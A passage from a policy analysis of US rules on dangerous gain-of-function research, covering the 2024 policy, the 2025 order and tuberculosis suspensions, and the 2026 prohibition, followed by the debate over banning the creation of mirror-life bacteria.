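Supporters credit the H5N1 experiments with improving surveillance. Fouchier and Kawaoka found different mutations, but the important ones affected the same surface protein and had similar effects on transmission. Sutton says researchers now examine this protein when a new H5N1 virus appears, and viruses with worrying changes get priority for risk assessment and vaccine development. Kawaoka says his results showed that countries should keep stockpiles of bird flu vaccine. Baric pioneered the hybrid method used in Wuhan, and says it helped him identify high-risk coronaviruses and test drugs against them.

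Lipsitch had already pointed to the misleading E627K mutation as a reason to doubt such warnings. He also cited a drug-resistant influenza virus that spread worldwide in the late 2000s. Virologists had earlier put its mutation into a common strain and found that it crippled the virus. But as that strain evolved further, the mutation became an advantage, so anyone who relied on the laboratory result would have wrongly dismissed it.

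Sutton replies that the biological change matters more than the particular mutation. If a virus has to change in a certain way before it can spread between mammals, scientists can look for that change even when different mutations cause it. This justifies the experiments better than a list of mutations to watch for, but it still depends on the same changes mattering in ferrets and in people.

Other sceptics think the aim is unrealistic. Simon Wain-Hobson, a microbiologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, argues that nobody can predict the next pandemic, which removes the main reason for the research. The evolutionary biologist Jesse Bloom points out that COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan, where scientists were doing this kind of work, and that their work did not help to stop it. That is a serious failure of prediction, though one missed pandemic does not prove the research could never help with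 another.

Imperiale, who supported publishing the H5N1 papers, thinks such experiments are rarely necessary. As H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, Sutton wanted more research on how it might adapt to people, while Imperiale suggested that health authorities could simply stockpile vaccine.

The best evidence of a benefit is that surveillance teams use the findings to set priorities. It is much harder to show that those priorities have prevented illness, or that safer research could not have produced nearly as good a guide. The scientists Schmidt interviewed struggled to name many important discoveries from the work. Lipsitch does accept some experiments on a virus that is already infecting millions of people, because a laboratory escape would then add less to the danger.

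### The policy of May 2024

In May 2024 the White House published a policy to replace the 2017 framework and the older rules on dual-use research. It created two categories. Category 1 expanded dual-use oversight from 15 listed agents to more than 80 agents and toxins. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning those that experiments had made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity, enough that they could seriously threaten public health or national security.

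The definition of Category 2 applied regardless of which virus the scientists started with. Officials reviewing the Wuhan hybrids under it could not have excluded them just because WIV1 was not a SARS virus, but they would still have had to predict whether the hybrids could cause a pandemic.

Researchers and their institutions would assess proposals first, and federal agencies would then review those that seemed dangerous. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal support for life-science research. The White House recommended, but did not require, similar oversight for privately funded work at institutions that received federal money (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The policy exempted some surveillance and vaccine research.

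Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He thought it was clearer than the old guidance but objected that the public would still learn little about the experiments under review. Anice Lowen, an influenza virologist at Emory University, called the policy's wider scope reasonable, though she expected more reviews and slower research. Some campaigners had wanted an independent agency to make the decisions, but the policy left those decisions with the departments that funded the work.

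The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement. The University of Georgia's *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* says the 2024 policy still took effect on 6 May. But Kuiken (2025), writing for Congress that July, found that the older policies the 2024 policy was meant to replace were still in force.

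## What has the US prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research done since 2025?

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement of the 2024 policy. The order also ended federal support for *dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research* in countries such as China and suspended support elsewhere until the replacement was ready. It defined this research by seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, together with a risk of significant consequences for society.

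Since 2012, US officials had used nearly the same seven outcomes to select dual-use research for review, but only in work with 15 agents. The order applied these outcomes to every infectious agent and toxin, and researchers now faced a halt instead of a review. The NIH suspended existing awards, whereas in 2014 it had asked scientists to pause.

### The tuberculosis suspensions

The NIH told grant holders to check their current projects against the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. According to a notice that the University of Maine reproduced, the agency would terminate support for DGOF research in countries of concern and in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for all other DGOF research. NIH officials also searched the agency's grants for DGOF research.

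By late July 2025 the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had sent the White House a letter listing 172 more for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards. Officials had flagged 12 of these under the clause on drug resistance.

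Most of the tuberculosis projects used common methods to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Others aimed to weaken the bacterium. Treatment Action Group argued that the scientists were studying resistance that already existed in nature, not adding to it. The group also cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list after NIH's own reviewers had judged them safe.

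Treatment Action Group wants the money restored, so it is not neutral. But if the report about Memoli is right, officials in one agency interpreted the same definition in opposite ways.

The suspensions probably did little to reduce the risk of a pandemic starting in an NIH-funded laboratory. The NIH said it was already funding no experiments like Ron Fouchier's by late 2024. About half of the awards it suspended were for research on a disease that already makes more than 10 million people ill each year. Some of the other projects may have been riskier.

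### The seven outcomes

The replacement policy was due in 2025, but the government released it on 28 July 2026, with a date of 20 July. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful;
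2. disrupting a beneficial immune response, or making immunisation against the agent less effective;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other measures against it, or helping it evade detection;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues the agent can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent;
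7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Almost any microbe can count as a biological agent. The definition covers microorganisms that can harm any living thing or spoil food, water or materials, so it includes the mould on a strawberry. UCLA (2026) told its researchers that the policy applies to all biological agents used in life-science research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a legal briefing, describes this as a shift from lists of pathogens to an assessment of risk.

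The seven outcomes have no minimum size, so a change that makes a virus slightly more stable falls under the fourth outcome just as a large change does. The drafters of the 2026 version also removed a limit on the outcome about immunity. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the 2012 wording, in which that outcome applied only to work "without clinical or agricultural justification".

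### Significant consequences

The research must also be of a kind that "could result in significant negative societal consequences", because a definition based on the outcomes alone would stop a great deal of ordinary microbiology. The policy defines such consequences as substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm product.

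These examples show the kind of harm the drafters had in mind, but they set no minimum death toll or financial loss. The definition also includes information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help somebody cause harm. A reviewer could therefore object to an experiment because of what scientists would publish, even if the organism itself could not hurt anyone.

For research that could have such consequences, the funding rule depends on how likely a listed outcome is:

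| Chance of a listed outcome | Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | Outside the definition | Allowed under the usual rules |
| More than trivial | Potential DGOF research | Allowed only after a special review |
| Substantial, or the researchers seek the outcome | DGOF research | Prohibited |

The policy gives no percentages for "non-trivial" or "substantial", so two reviewers could agree that an outcome has a 10 per cent chance and still put the project in different categories.

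A project can also become prohibited because of its result. If an experiment unexpectedly achieves a listed outcome and could have serious consequences, the lead researcher must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. This requirement, unlike a rule based only on prediction, could have applied to the Australian mousepox experiment once the scientists had their results. However, it relies on researchers to recognise and report the danger.

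### Medicine, mirror organisms and software

The prohibition has no clear exemption for research that would help patients. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible harm. According to the introduction, the policy does not prohibit developing these countermeasures.

Reviewers might decide that a large enough medical benefit takes a project outside the definition, so the government can fund it. Or they might consider benefits only in doubtful cases, because the policy also describes research that nobody should do "in any circumstance". A scientist planning a vaccine study could not tell from the policy's text which interpretation her reviewers would choose.

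Another footnote lists the creation of mirror organisms, which immune systems might be unable to fight, under the outcome of making an agent more harmful. This placement is odd because nobody has made a mirror organism whose harmfulness could increase. The footnote mentions only creation, so it does not settle whether the government may fund steps toward creating one.

Purely computational research remains eligible for federal funding unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. A grant can therefore pay for software that designs a new virus, but if the proposal includes making the virus, reviewers must apply the DGOF definition. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

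This exemption spares a lot of harmless modelling. It also fits the administration's wish to use AI in research, which Nextgov connects with the Genesis Mission, a programme launched in November 2025. But a published design could help someone who can build it without a federal grant.

The international rules are much less selective. They prohibit federal funding for all life-science research in countries of concern, however harmless. Officials might want such a rule because of the earlier dispute over EcoHealth Alliance's work in Wuhan, but it covers all biological research in a country rather than one dangerous area. In other countries, an agency may fund research that could threaten public health or security only after it has assessed the threat and the quality of local oversight.

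### Review and penalties

A potential DGOF project has to go through these steps before it can receive federal money:

1. The lead researcher compares the project with the definition and attests to her conclusion in writing.
2. If the project might qualify, she and a new committee at her institution carry out an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.
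3. If a funding agency is considering the proposal, they write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not become DGOF research.
4. A single federal review body examines these documents and makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the project. If it does, the institution's committee checks the work at least once a year.

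Institutions must make their own attestations too, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of American biological societies.

The federal body is officially called the "independent third-party review body", but federal funding agencies will set it up and government officials may be members, so it will be less independent than the separate agency some campaigners wanted. It should still be more open than the anonymous committee that reviewed projects under the 2017 framework, because it must provide its members' names and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The 90-day target would also be a large improvement, since one COVID-19 researcher waited more than two years for a rejection.

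The policy contradicts itself about what the review can approve. One passage permits potential DGOF research after review, but the definition of the required plan rules out "a plan on how to allow for the performance of" such research. Read literally, the definition would force researchers to change an experiment until it had no realistic chance of a listed outcome, at which point they would not need special permission.

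Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as a violation by her employer. According to Mondaq, institutions that submit inaccurate certifications could also face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against obtaining government money dishonestly.

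Even a researcher who has not lied can lose funding for failing to recognise and report DGOF research that nobody had anticipated. She may lose her laboratory if she wrongly clears a dangerous project, whereas wrongly flagging a harmless one may mean losing several months to a review. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year. Cautious scientists therefore have good reason to flag anything doubtful or choose another topic.

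### Three experiments under the definition

A team that repeated Fouchier's work by adapting H5N1 bird flu to spread among ferrets would be trying to change which animals the virus can infect and to make it more transmissible, which are two of the listed outcomes. A resulting pandemic would plainly have significant consequences for society. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the policy as prohibiting such experiments, and most reviewers would probably agree.

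Fouchier's argument that such a virus might not spread among people would matter little, because the policy requires only that serious harm "could" result. His argument about preparing for a pandemic would depend on how much weight reviewers gave the footnote on medical benefits.

Reviewers would find it harder to classify Troy Sutton's safer study of H7N9 bird flu, which used a weakened virus in laboratory dishes. One reviewer might allow the study because the weakened virus could not cause an epidemic. Another might object that a list of mutations affecting transmission is an information hazard.

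In a typical drug-resistance experiment, scientists expose tuberculosis bacteria to a drug and compare the genes of the survivors with those of the original strain. The survivors resist the drug, so the experiment almost always produces an outcome on the prohibition's list. Whether the government may fund it therefore depends only on the possible consequences.

A strict reviewer would worry that an escaped strain could cause an outbreak that doctors would struggle to treat. Treatment Action Group itself notes that a tuberculosis outbreak in Kansas and Missouri strained local government resources in early 2025. A permissive reviewer would answer that resistant strains already circulate, that tuberculosis spreads more slowly than influenza, and that knowing the genes helps doctors choose the right drug.

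Which drug the bacteria resist should matter a great deal. Resistance to an old drug adds little danger if many natural strains already have it. Resistance to a new drug that still works against otherwise untreatable infections is more serious, and a special review would be reasonable. The definition allows reviewers to make this distinction but doesn't require them to.

Scientists can avoid some of the risk by putting individual genes from the tuberculosis bacterium into a harmless, faster-growing relative. But a gene that helps the relative survive attack by immune cells arguably makes it more harmful, and increased harmfulness is also on the list. Godbold and colleagues classify most experiments that transfer such genes between microbes as DGOF research. A reviewer who also considered the consequences for society would probably clear many of them. Otherwise, reviews would discourage scientists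 from using a safer substitute for the real pathogen.

The third experiment alters a weakened vaccine virus to grow faster so that a manufacturer can produce more doses. Faster growth is not itself a listed outcome, but one reviewer might think it could make a live vaccine more harmful, or notice that adapting the virus to the cells used to grow it changes which tissues it can infect. Another would point out that a weakened strain is unlikely to damage society and that the policy permits developing medical products. The project should usually be eligible for funding, though perhaps only after review.

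### How often do experts disagree?

Godbold and colleagues tested how consistently experts apply the seven outcomes. They gave 22 papers on altered viruses to three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience in virology or biodefence. All three agreed that nine papers were DGOF research and six were not, but they disagreed about the other seven.

Three of the papers involved viruses that scientists had altered, or might alter, to replicate faster, as in the vaccine example. All three specialists thought that the experiment on Japanese encephalitis virus was DGOF research. Two thought so about the hepatitis C virus paper, and one about the herpes simplex virus paper. These were not vaccine strains, and the details differed, but the verdicts show that experts have no common rule for deciding when faster growth makes a virus more dangerous.

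The study may understate the disagreement. The most experienced specialist first wrote an assessment of each paper, and the other two then agreed or disagreed with it, so their judgements were not independent. All three also knew the results of the experiments, whereas a funding agency has to predict them. The published table seems to list one paper twice, with a unanimous verdict in one row and a split verdict in the other, so the totals may be slightly wrong.

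In the same study, Godbold and colleagues searched for papers with the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Of the 20,099 they found, 73 per cent were about mutations in human genes or similar topics that don't involve microbes. Only 145 initially seemed to meet the criteria for DGOF research, and 86 of those reported experiments. The researchers' final count of DGOF papers was 15.

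That count excluded 47 papers on drug resistance. In most of them, scientists had studied resistance in natural strains without moving genes into another microbe. The NIH, by contrast, had flagged 12 tuberculosis awards under the clause on drug resistance. Papers differ from grant proposals, but the same disagreement had already appeared inside the NIH.

Searching for the phrase "gain of function" would also miss much of the relevant research. Godbold and colleagues found 62 papers in which scientists had transferred genes linked to disease into a different microbe, and only 12 mentioned the phrase. They recommend judging proposals by the known effects of the genes involved, which is their own speciality. They accept that nobody can predict how dangerous a whole organism will be from its genes alone.

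In September 2026, RAND, a policy research organisation that employs one of the study's authors, proposed a common method for federal agencies. Its working paper, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), recommends transparent decisions based on defined, objective criteria that both human experts and AI systems could use. The paper may not have been formally peer reviewed.

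Objective criteria could make decisions more consistent. For example, an agency could specify how much more transmissible a virus must become before it counts as dangerous. But someone would still have to choose the limit and decide how much risk a possible vaccine can justify. If the limit were wrong, every reviewer would make the same mistake.

### Support and criticism

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research, which he said could endanger American lives (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). He also wanted scientists to consider the risks and benefits of every experiment, whatever its classification. In an opinion article quoted by Nextgov, he argued that some kinds of research are too risky to pursue and that the whole biomedical profession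 must watch for danger.

Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of the bird flu experiments, welcomed the ban on creating mirror organisms. He also approved of the special review for uncertain cases, because no list can cover everything that biologists might do.

ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, warned that the broad categories would make it harder to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Other specialists feared the policy would weaken outbreak preparations, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). ASM represents scientists who could lose funding, but they are also best placed to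 know which experiments use the affected methods.

Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, has campaigned for tighter controls for more than a decade. He cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts complained that it was vague and too broad. He was still unsure about the policy that replaced it, and thought officials could make it anything from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

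Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research. The policy's text does not establish that intention, and the special review lets officials approve useful work. But the tuberculosis suspensions give her reason to expect officials to interpret the policy broadly. Godbold and colleagues also think uncertainty is probably making scientists hesitate to propose important research, although they do not estimate how many.

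### Progress by late 2026

Federal agencies had until about 18 October 2026 to establish the review body and until about 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. By late November neither seems to have appeared, though agencies may have acted without announcing it. Another passage of the policy gives departments 180 days to issue guidance, so some officials may think they have until about 16 January 2027. Institutions have until the same date to set up their committees, appoint a responsible official and start training researchers.

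The delay matters to scientists whose awards the NIH suspended in 2025. The agency told them in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged research would remain paused until the guidance and the review body were in place. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described the research as paused in early September, about 14 months after the first suspensions. The projects had probably not resumed by late November. When the general suspension ends, projects that officials consider potential DGOF research will still have to go through the new review.

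Privately funded research remains largely outside the prohibition. A university that receives federal life-science money must check all its biological research and report any privately funded dangerous gain-of-function work every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop that work. A company without federal funding does not have to report anything, though it could find it harder to get government money later if it lacks comparable oversight.

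The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require new legislation. The 2025 order called for a legislative proposal, and the 2026 policy leaves the question to a working group from several agencies. Senator Rand Paul introduced the Risky Research Review Act in 2025, which would let an independent board block federal funding for high-risk life-science research. The bill would take the final funding decision away from the agencies that fund the work, but it would not stop a company from funding such research itself.

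## Can research be banned before anyone is able to do it?

The US prohibition of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, although nobody yet knows how to make one. Dozens of scientists, including some who once hoped to build a mirror cell, now want to rule it out before any laboratory can try.

### Molecular handedness

Many molecules have two forms that are mirror images of each other and, like a left and a right hand, cannot be rotated to match. Chemists call this property *chirality*. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed nucleotides instead.

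Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. An enzyme that cuts up natural proteins usually does not fit a mirror protein, just as a left glove does not fit a right hand. Mirror molecules therefore tend to last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response, which makes them attractive as drugs. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, counts dozens of mirror molecules in development for cancer, infections and other diseases.

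Unlike a drug molecule, a bacterium can multiply. Somebody would have to build the first mirror bacterium, because evolution works in small steps and could not switch every important molecule in an existing organism to its mirror image at once.

### How a mirror bacterium might spread

In December 2024 the journal *Science* published a warning from 38 researchers. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, described how an escaped mirror bacterium might cause a disaster:

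1. **It finds food.** Mirror bacteria could not use many natural nutrients, but *E. coli* and many other bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. These exist in many environments, including inside animals.
2. **It enters a body.** Bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system normally clears them.
3. **The immune system responds weakly.** Immune cells recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules. They also cut up a microbe's proteins and display the pieces, which helps to trigger antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies.
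4. **It multiplies.** The bacterium would not need special adaptations to its host, so it might infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants.
5. **It persists outdoors.** The viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might leave it alone.

Adamala and her colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought that mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but that nobody could deploy such defences across whole ecosystems.

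They also rejected the idea of building a weakened mirror bacterium that needs an artificial nutrient to survive, an approach similar to the Foresight Institute's proposal for replicators that depend on artificial vitamins. The bacterium might evolve to survive without the nutrient, and another scientist could fairly easily engineer a version that doesn't need it.

All this remains a prediction. British experts who met in January 2025 said the wrong handedness might also stop a mirror bacterium from invading cells or causing disease in other ways. They did not know how far this would offset its ability to evade the immune system, according to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025). Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, accepted that there was too little information to estimate the risk definitively, IFLScience reported.

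### How far away is it?

Adamala and her colleagues thought the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away. Two of them later gave the group's range as 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health. The British experts broadly agreed on "at least decades". Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) reports that doing it within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost at about half a billion dollars over 10 to 30 years, so these estimates are very rough.

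Making mirror molecules is slow, according to Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China does this work. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest single chain reported by September 2025. Since 2016 it has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, and it is still years from succeeding. A whole mirror bacterium would need hundreds to thousands of different components, correctly folded and put together.

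Nobody has assembled a self-replicating cell from parts, even ordinary ones such as the working ribosomes that biologists can extract from natural cells. Once somebody does, and once chemists can make mirror versions of all the parts, the same method should produce a mirror cell. Adamala and her colleagues also considered another route, in which engineers would make a natural bacterium produce mirror molecules and then convert it step by step into a mirror cell. Zhu sees too little evidence that this would work.

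### The 2024 warning

The signatories worked in nine countries and included the Nobel laureates Gregory Winter and Jack Szostak, the geneticist Craig Venter, and Thomas Inglesby, who had defended the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, published by Asimov Press, reports that Kay and the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala had once hoped to help create mirror life. A separate 299-page technical report set out the evidence cautiously, using "may" and "possible" hundreds of times.

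The signatories made several requests:

- Nobody should create a mirror organism, even one with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.
- Authorities should not permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders should announce that they will not pay for it.
- Governments and scientists should prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell.
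- Governments should consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA.

They wanted no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and nucleic acids for other purposes. Chemists could continue to develop mirror drugs, enzymes and *aptamers*, which are short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a chosen target. Most research on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness could continue too.

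The first request has no end date, and it places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. Researchers can gather some of the missing evidence by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. But the British experts thought that many of the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life existed. If they are right, nobody could fully meet that burden without first breaking the ban, so the ban would be permanent in practice.

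### From warning to policy

Some researchers stopped their own work. The US National Science Foundation gave nearly $4 million in 2019 to teams in San Diego and at Yale that wanted to build mirror cells, and funders in Europe and China supported related projects. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that these projects have since shrunk or ended, and that the signatories know of nobody still trying to create mirror bacteria. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that some laboratories had said they aimed to build a viable mirror cell.

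Scientific and international bodies then took up the idea, but few of their statements bind anyone.

| Statement or policy | Main request or rule | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar anniversary statement, 2025 | Do not create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks | Nobody |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A precautionary global moratorium | Nobody |
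| UK Research and Innovation, October 2025 | Treat mirror biology as a topic with a potential for misuse | No ban; it guides researchers who seek its funding |
| Several American funders | No money for work aimed at creating mirror life | Their grant holders |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board, March 2026 | A global forum to agree on red lines | Nobody |
| RAND, July 2026 | A US commitment never to develop mirror life, and talks with China | Nobody |
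| US government, July 2026 | No federal money for creating mirror organisms | Recipients of federal research money |

The Asilomar statement was one of 27 that participants endorsed at the meeting, and each needed the support of only a tenth of them, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* rates mirror molecules as a low risk and self-replicating mirror life as an extremely high one. Nidhi Kalra and her colleagues at RAND wanted the United States to start work on legislation and treaties early because both take a long time.

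A privately funded laboratory could therefore try to build a mirror cell without breaking any of these rules. The Biological Weapons Convention would probably forbid a government to make one as a weapon, since the treaty covers any biological agent without a peaceful justification, but it may not apply to a scientist acting out of curiosity. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (BBC Science Focus, 2026) describes one proposal to use the treaty to ban research on mirror cells explicitly.

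Specialists are also less united than the official statements suggest. At an American meeting in 2025, organisers polled about 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists and officials on whether to ban research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, 27 per cent favoured a ban, 31 per cent opposed it and 42 per cent were unsure. No respondent thought creating mirror life would be risk-free, but 36 per cent said they did not know how risky it would be.

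### Where to draw the line

Writing a ban on the finished organism is easy compared with deciding which precursor research to allow. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line should not come just before the final bad outcome, because even a small breach would then put the world at risk. The line also has to leave room for the useful molecules, in which his company has an interest.

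A sociologist, a philosopher, a bioethicist and two synthetic biologists took up this problem in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025). The two biologists, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had both signed the *Science* warning. All five oppose creating mirror bacteria, but they feared that some scientists would think the warning allowed every step short of creating one, while others would think it forbade anything that might one day help to do so. The second reading could stifle biochemistry.

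They pictured the research as a slippery slope, with ordinary biochemistry at the top and the release of a mirror bacterium at the bottom. Scientists could set up barriers along the slope and stop at each one, where they and the public would weigh the benefits and risks before deciding whether to keep the barrier or move it.

A good barrier has to be clear and mark a difference that people care about. Permitting gene editing only for "serious" diseases would be a poor barrier, because people disagree about which diseases are serious. A limit based on an animal's intelligence would also fail, because nobody could justify stopping at one point on a continuous scale. Evans and his colleagues prefer the line between editing a patient's own cells and making changes that descendants inherit. Their claim that this line has held for 50 years overlooks the scientist He Jiankui, who crossed it in 2018.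 The line was still clear enough that other scientists recognised the breach at once.

They proposed five possible barriers for mirror life:

1. **Building an ordinary ribosome from scratch.** Stopping here would block the path early, but it would also cost biologists a good deal of unrelated knowledge.
2. **Building a mirror ribosome.** No mirror cell could live without one, and a scientist who made one would know it.
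3. **Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or cell wall.** This step is also easy to recognise, but it is so close to a cell that further progress might be hard to stop.
4. **Making a mirror cell that can reproduce.** Scientists could build only cells that cannot copy themselves, though they would have little reason to do the work if they had to stop there.
5. **Making a mirror cell that can reproduce outside the laboratory.** Scientists would have to keep the cells dependent on tightly controlled conditions, a safeguard that Adamala and her colleagues consider inadequate.

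Evans and his colleagues did not insist on any of these, but they suggested that the mirror ribosome could be "the prohibited step for now". Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, would also prefer that nobody make one. He could accept using mirror ribosomes to make molecules outside cells if nobody ever put the ribosomes into an organism or a synthetic cell.

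The table puts the main steps in rough order of difficulty.

| Step | Progress | Who would stop here |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror peptides and short strands of mirror DNA | Routine; companies sell the DNA | None of the proposals |
| Mirror enzymes | Laboratories have made several, including some that copy mirror DNA | None of the proposals |
| Long strands of mirror DNA | More than a thousand units | The British experts suggested a size limit, short of a self-replicating genome |
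| Mirror ribosome | Parts only | Evans and colleagues, provisionally; Fady, by preference |
| Complete mirror genome or set of proteins | Not achieved | Adamala and colleagues |
| Living mirror cell | Not achieved | Everyone who wants a ban |

The main gap is between the fourth and fifth rows. Adamala and her colleagues did not mention the mirror ribosome in their article. Some of the people behind the warning have since taken a stricter position, arguing in slides published by the National Academies against funding any research that aims to establish "key enabling technologies". A mirror ribosome would probably count as one, because it could mass-produce the proteins that a mirror cell needs.

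The mirror ribosome seems the best place to draw a provisional line. It is a single recognisable object. A limit on DNA length would be arbitrary, and a builder could evade it by buying short strands and joining them. Every mirror cell would also need mirror ribosomes, however it was built. But if someone converted a natural bacterium step by step, a working mirror ribosome might appear only near the end, leaving little time to reconsider.

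### Zhu's case against early limits

Zhu objects to early limits on basic research, but he agrees that a ban on creating dangerous organisms, whatever their handedness, should be uncontroversial. More than a dozen researchers, including him, have started a voluntary effort to define ethical boundaries for the field.

Zhu argues that a mirror ribosome would greatly speed up drug discovery because it could produce mirror peptides in large numbers for testing. Basic research on mirror molecules might also help explain why life uses only one handedness, and perhaps how life began. Other possible products include durable DNA for storing data and enzymes that break down plastic. Zhu compares an early ban to outlawing molecular cloning long before anyone had used it to make insulin.

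The comparison applies to the mirror ribosome but not to the mirror bacterium. Adamala and her colleagues would allow all of Zhu's existing molecules, and they argue that chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. The World Health Organization agrees that chemical synthesis could meet the need for treatments (*Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). The British experts were less optimistic because chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror molecules on a large scale. A ban on mirror ribosomes could therefore delay useful drugs, and nobody has estimated by how much.

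Zhu would wait to add restrictions until somebody first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts. Governments could then decide what rules they need. He thinks they would still have time, because a mirror version would be much harder to make.

Kalra and her colleagues reject this kind of approach because they expect few reliable warning signs and think the first mirror organism might already be impossible to contain. Zhu's checkpoint would be a clear sign, but research that takes the conversion route might not reach it. Governments can also be slow to agree. They negotiated over human cloning at the United Nations for more than three years and produced only a nonbinding declaration. It would be safer to ban the finished organism now and reconsider the rules on precursors if research reaches Zhu's checkpoint.

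### Is the danger overstated?

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, considers the evidence for immune evasion weak. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror peptides had provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He expects drug-resistant natural microbes to be the greater threat.

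Other critics point to glycans, complex sugars that help immune cells tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. The handedness of glycans varies more across species than that of proteins or DNA. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune reaction than the isolated mirror proteins scientists have tested.

The immunologists Ruslan Medzhitov and Yasmine Belkaid signed the warning. Medzhitov told AAI (2025), a society of immunologists, that mirror bacteria could devastate the world if they got out of control. Ireland cites a simulation study, co-written by Fady, in which few existing antibiotics seemed likely to work against them. WHO expects a handful to be useful. Even good antibiotics would protect patients and perhaps livestock, but not wild plants and animals.

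The doubt about immunity is harder to dismiss, and Fady himself has called for tests. His centre offers grants for experiments on how mirror molecules interact with immune systems and antibiotics, which can be done without making a mirror cell. If immune cells recognised mirror glycans well, the case for restricting precursors would be considerably weaker. The risk to ecosystems would remain, because it also depends on whether viruses and predators can kill mirror bacteria.

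### Does a warning advertise the hazard?

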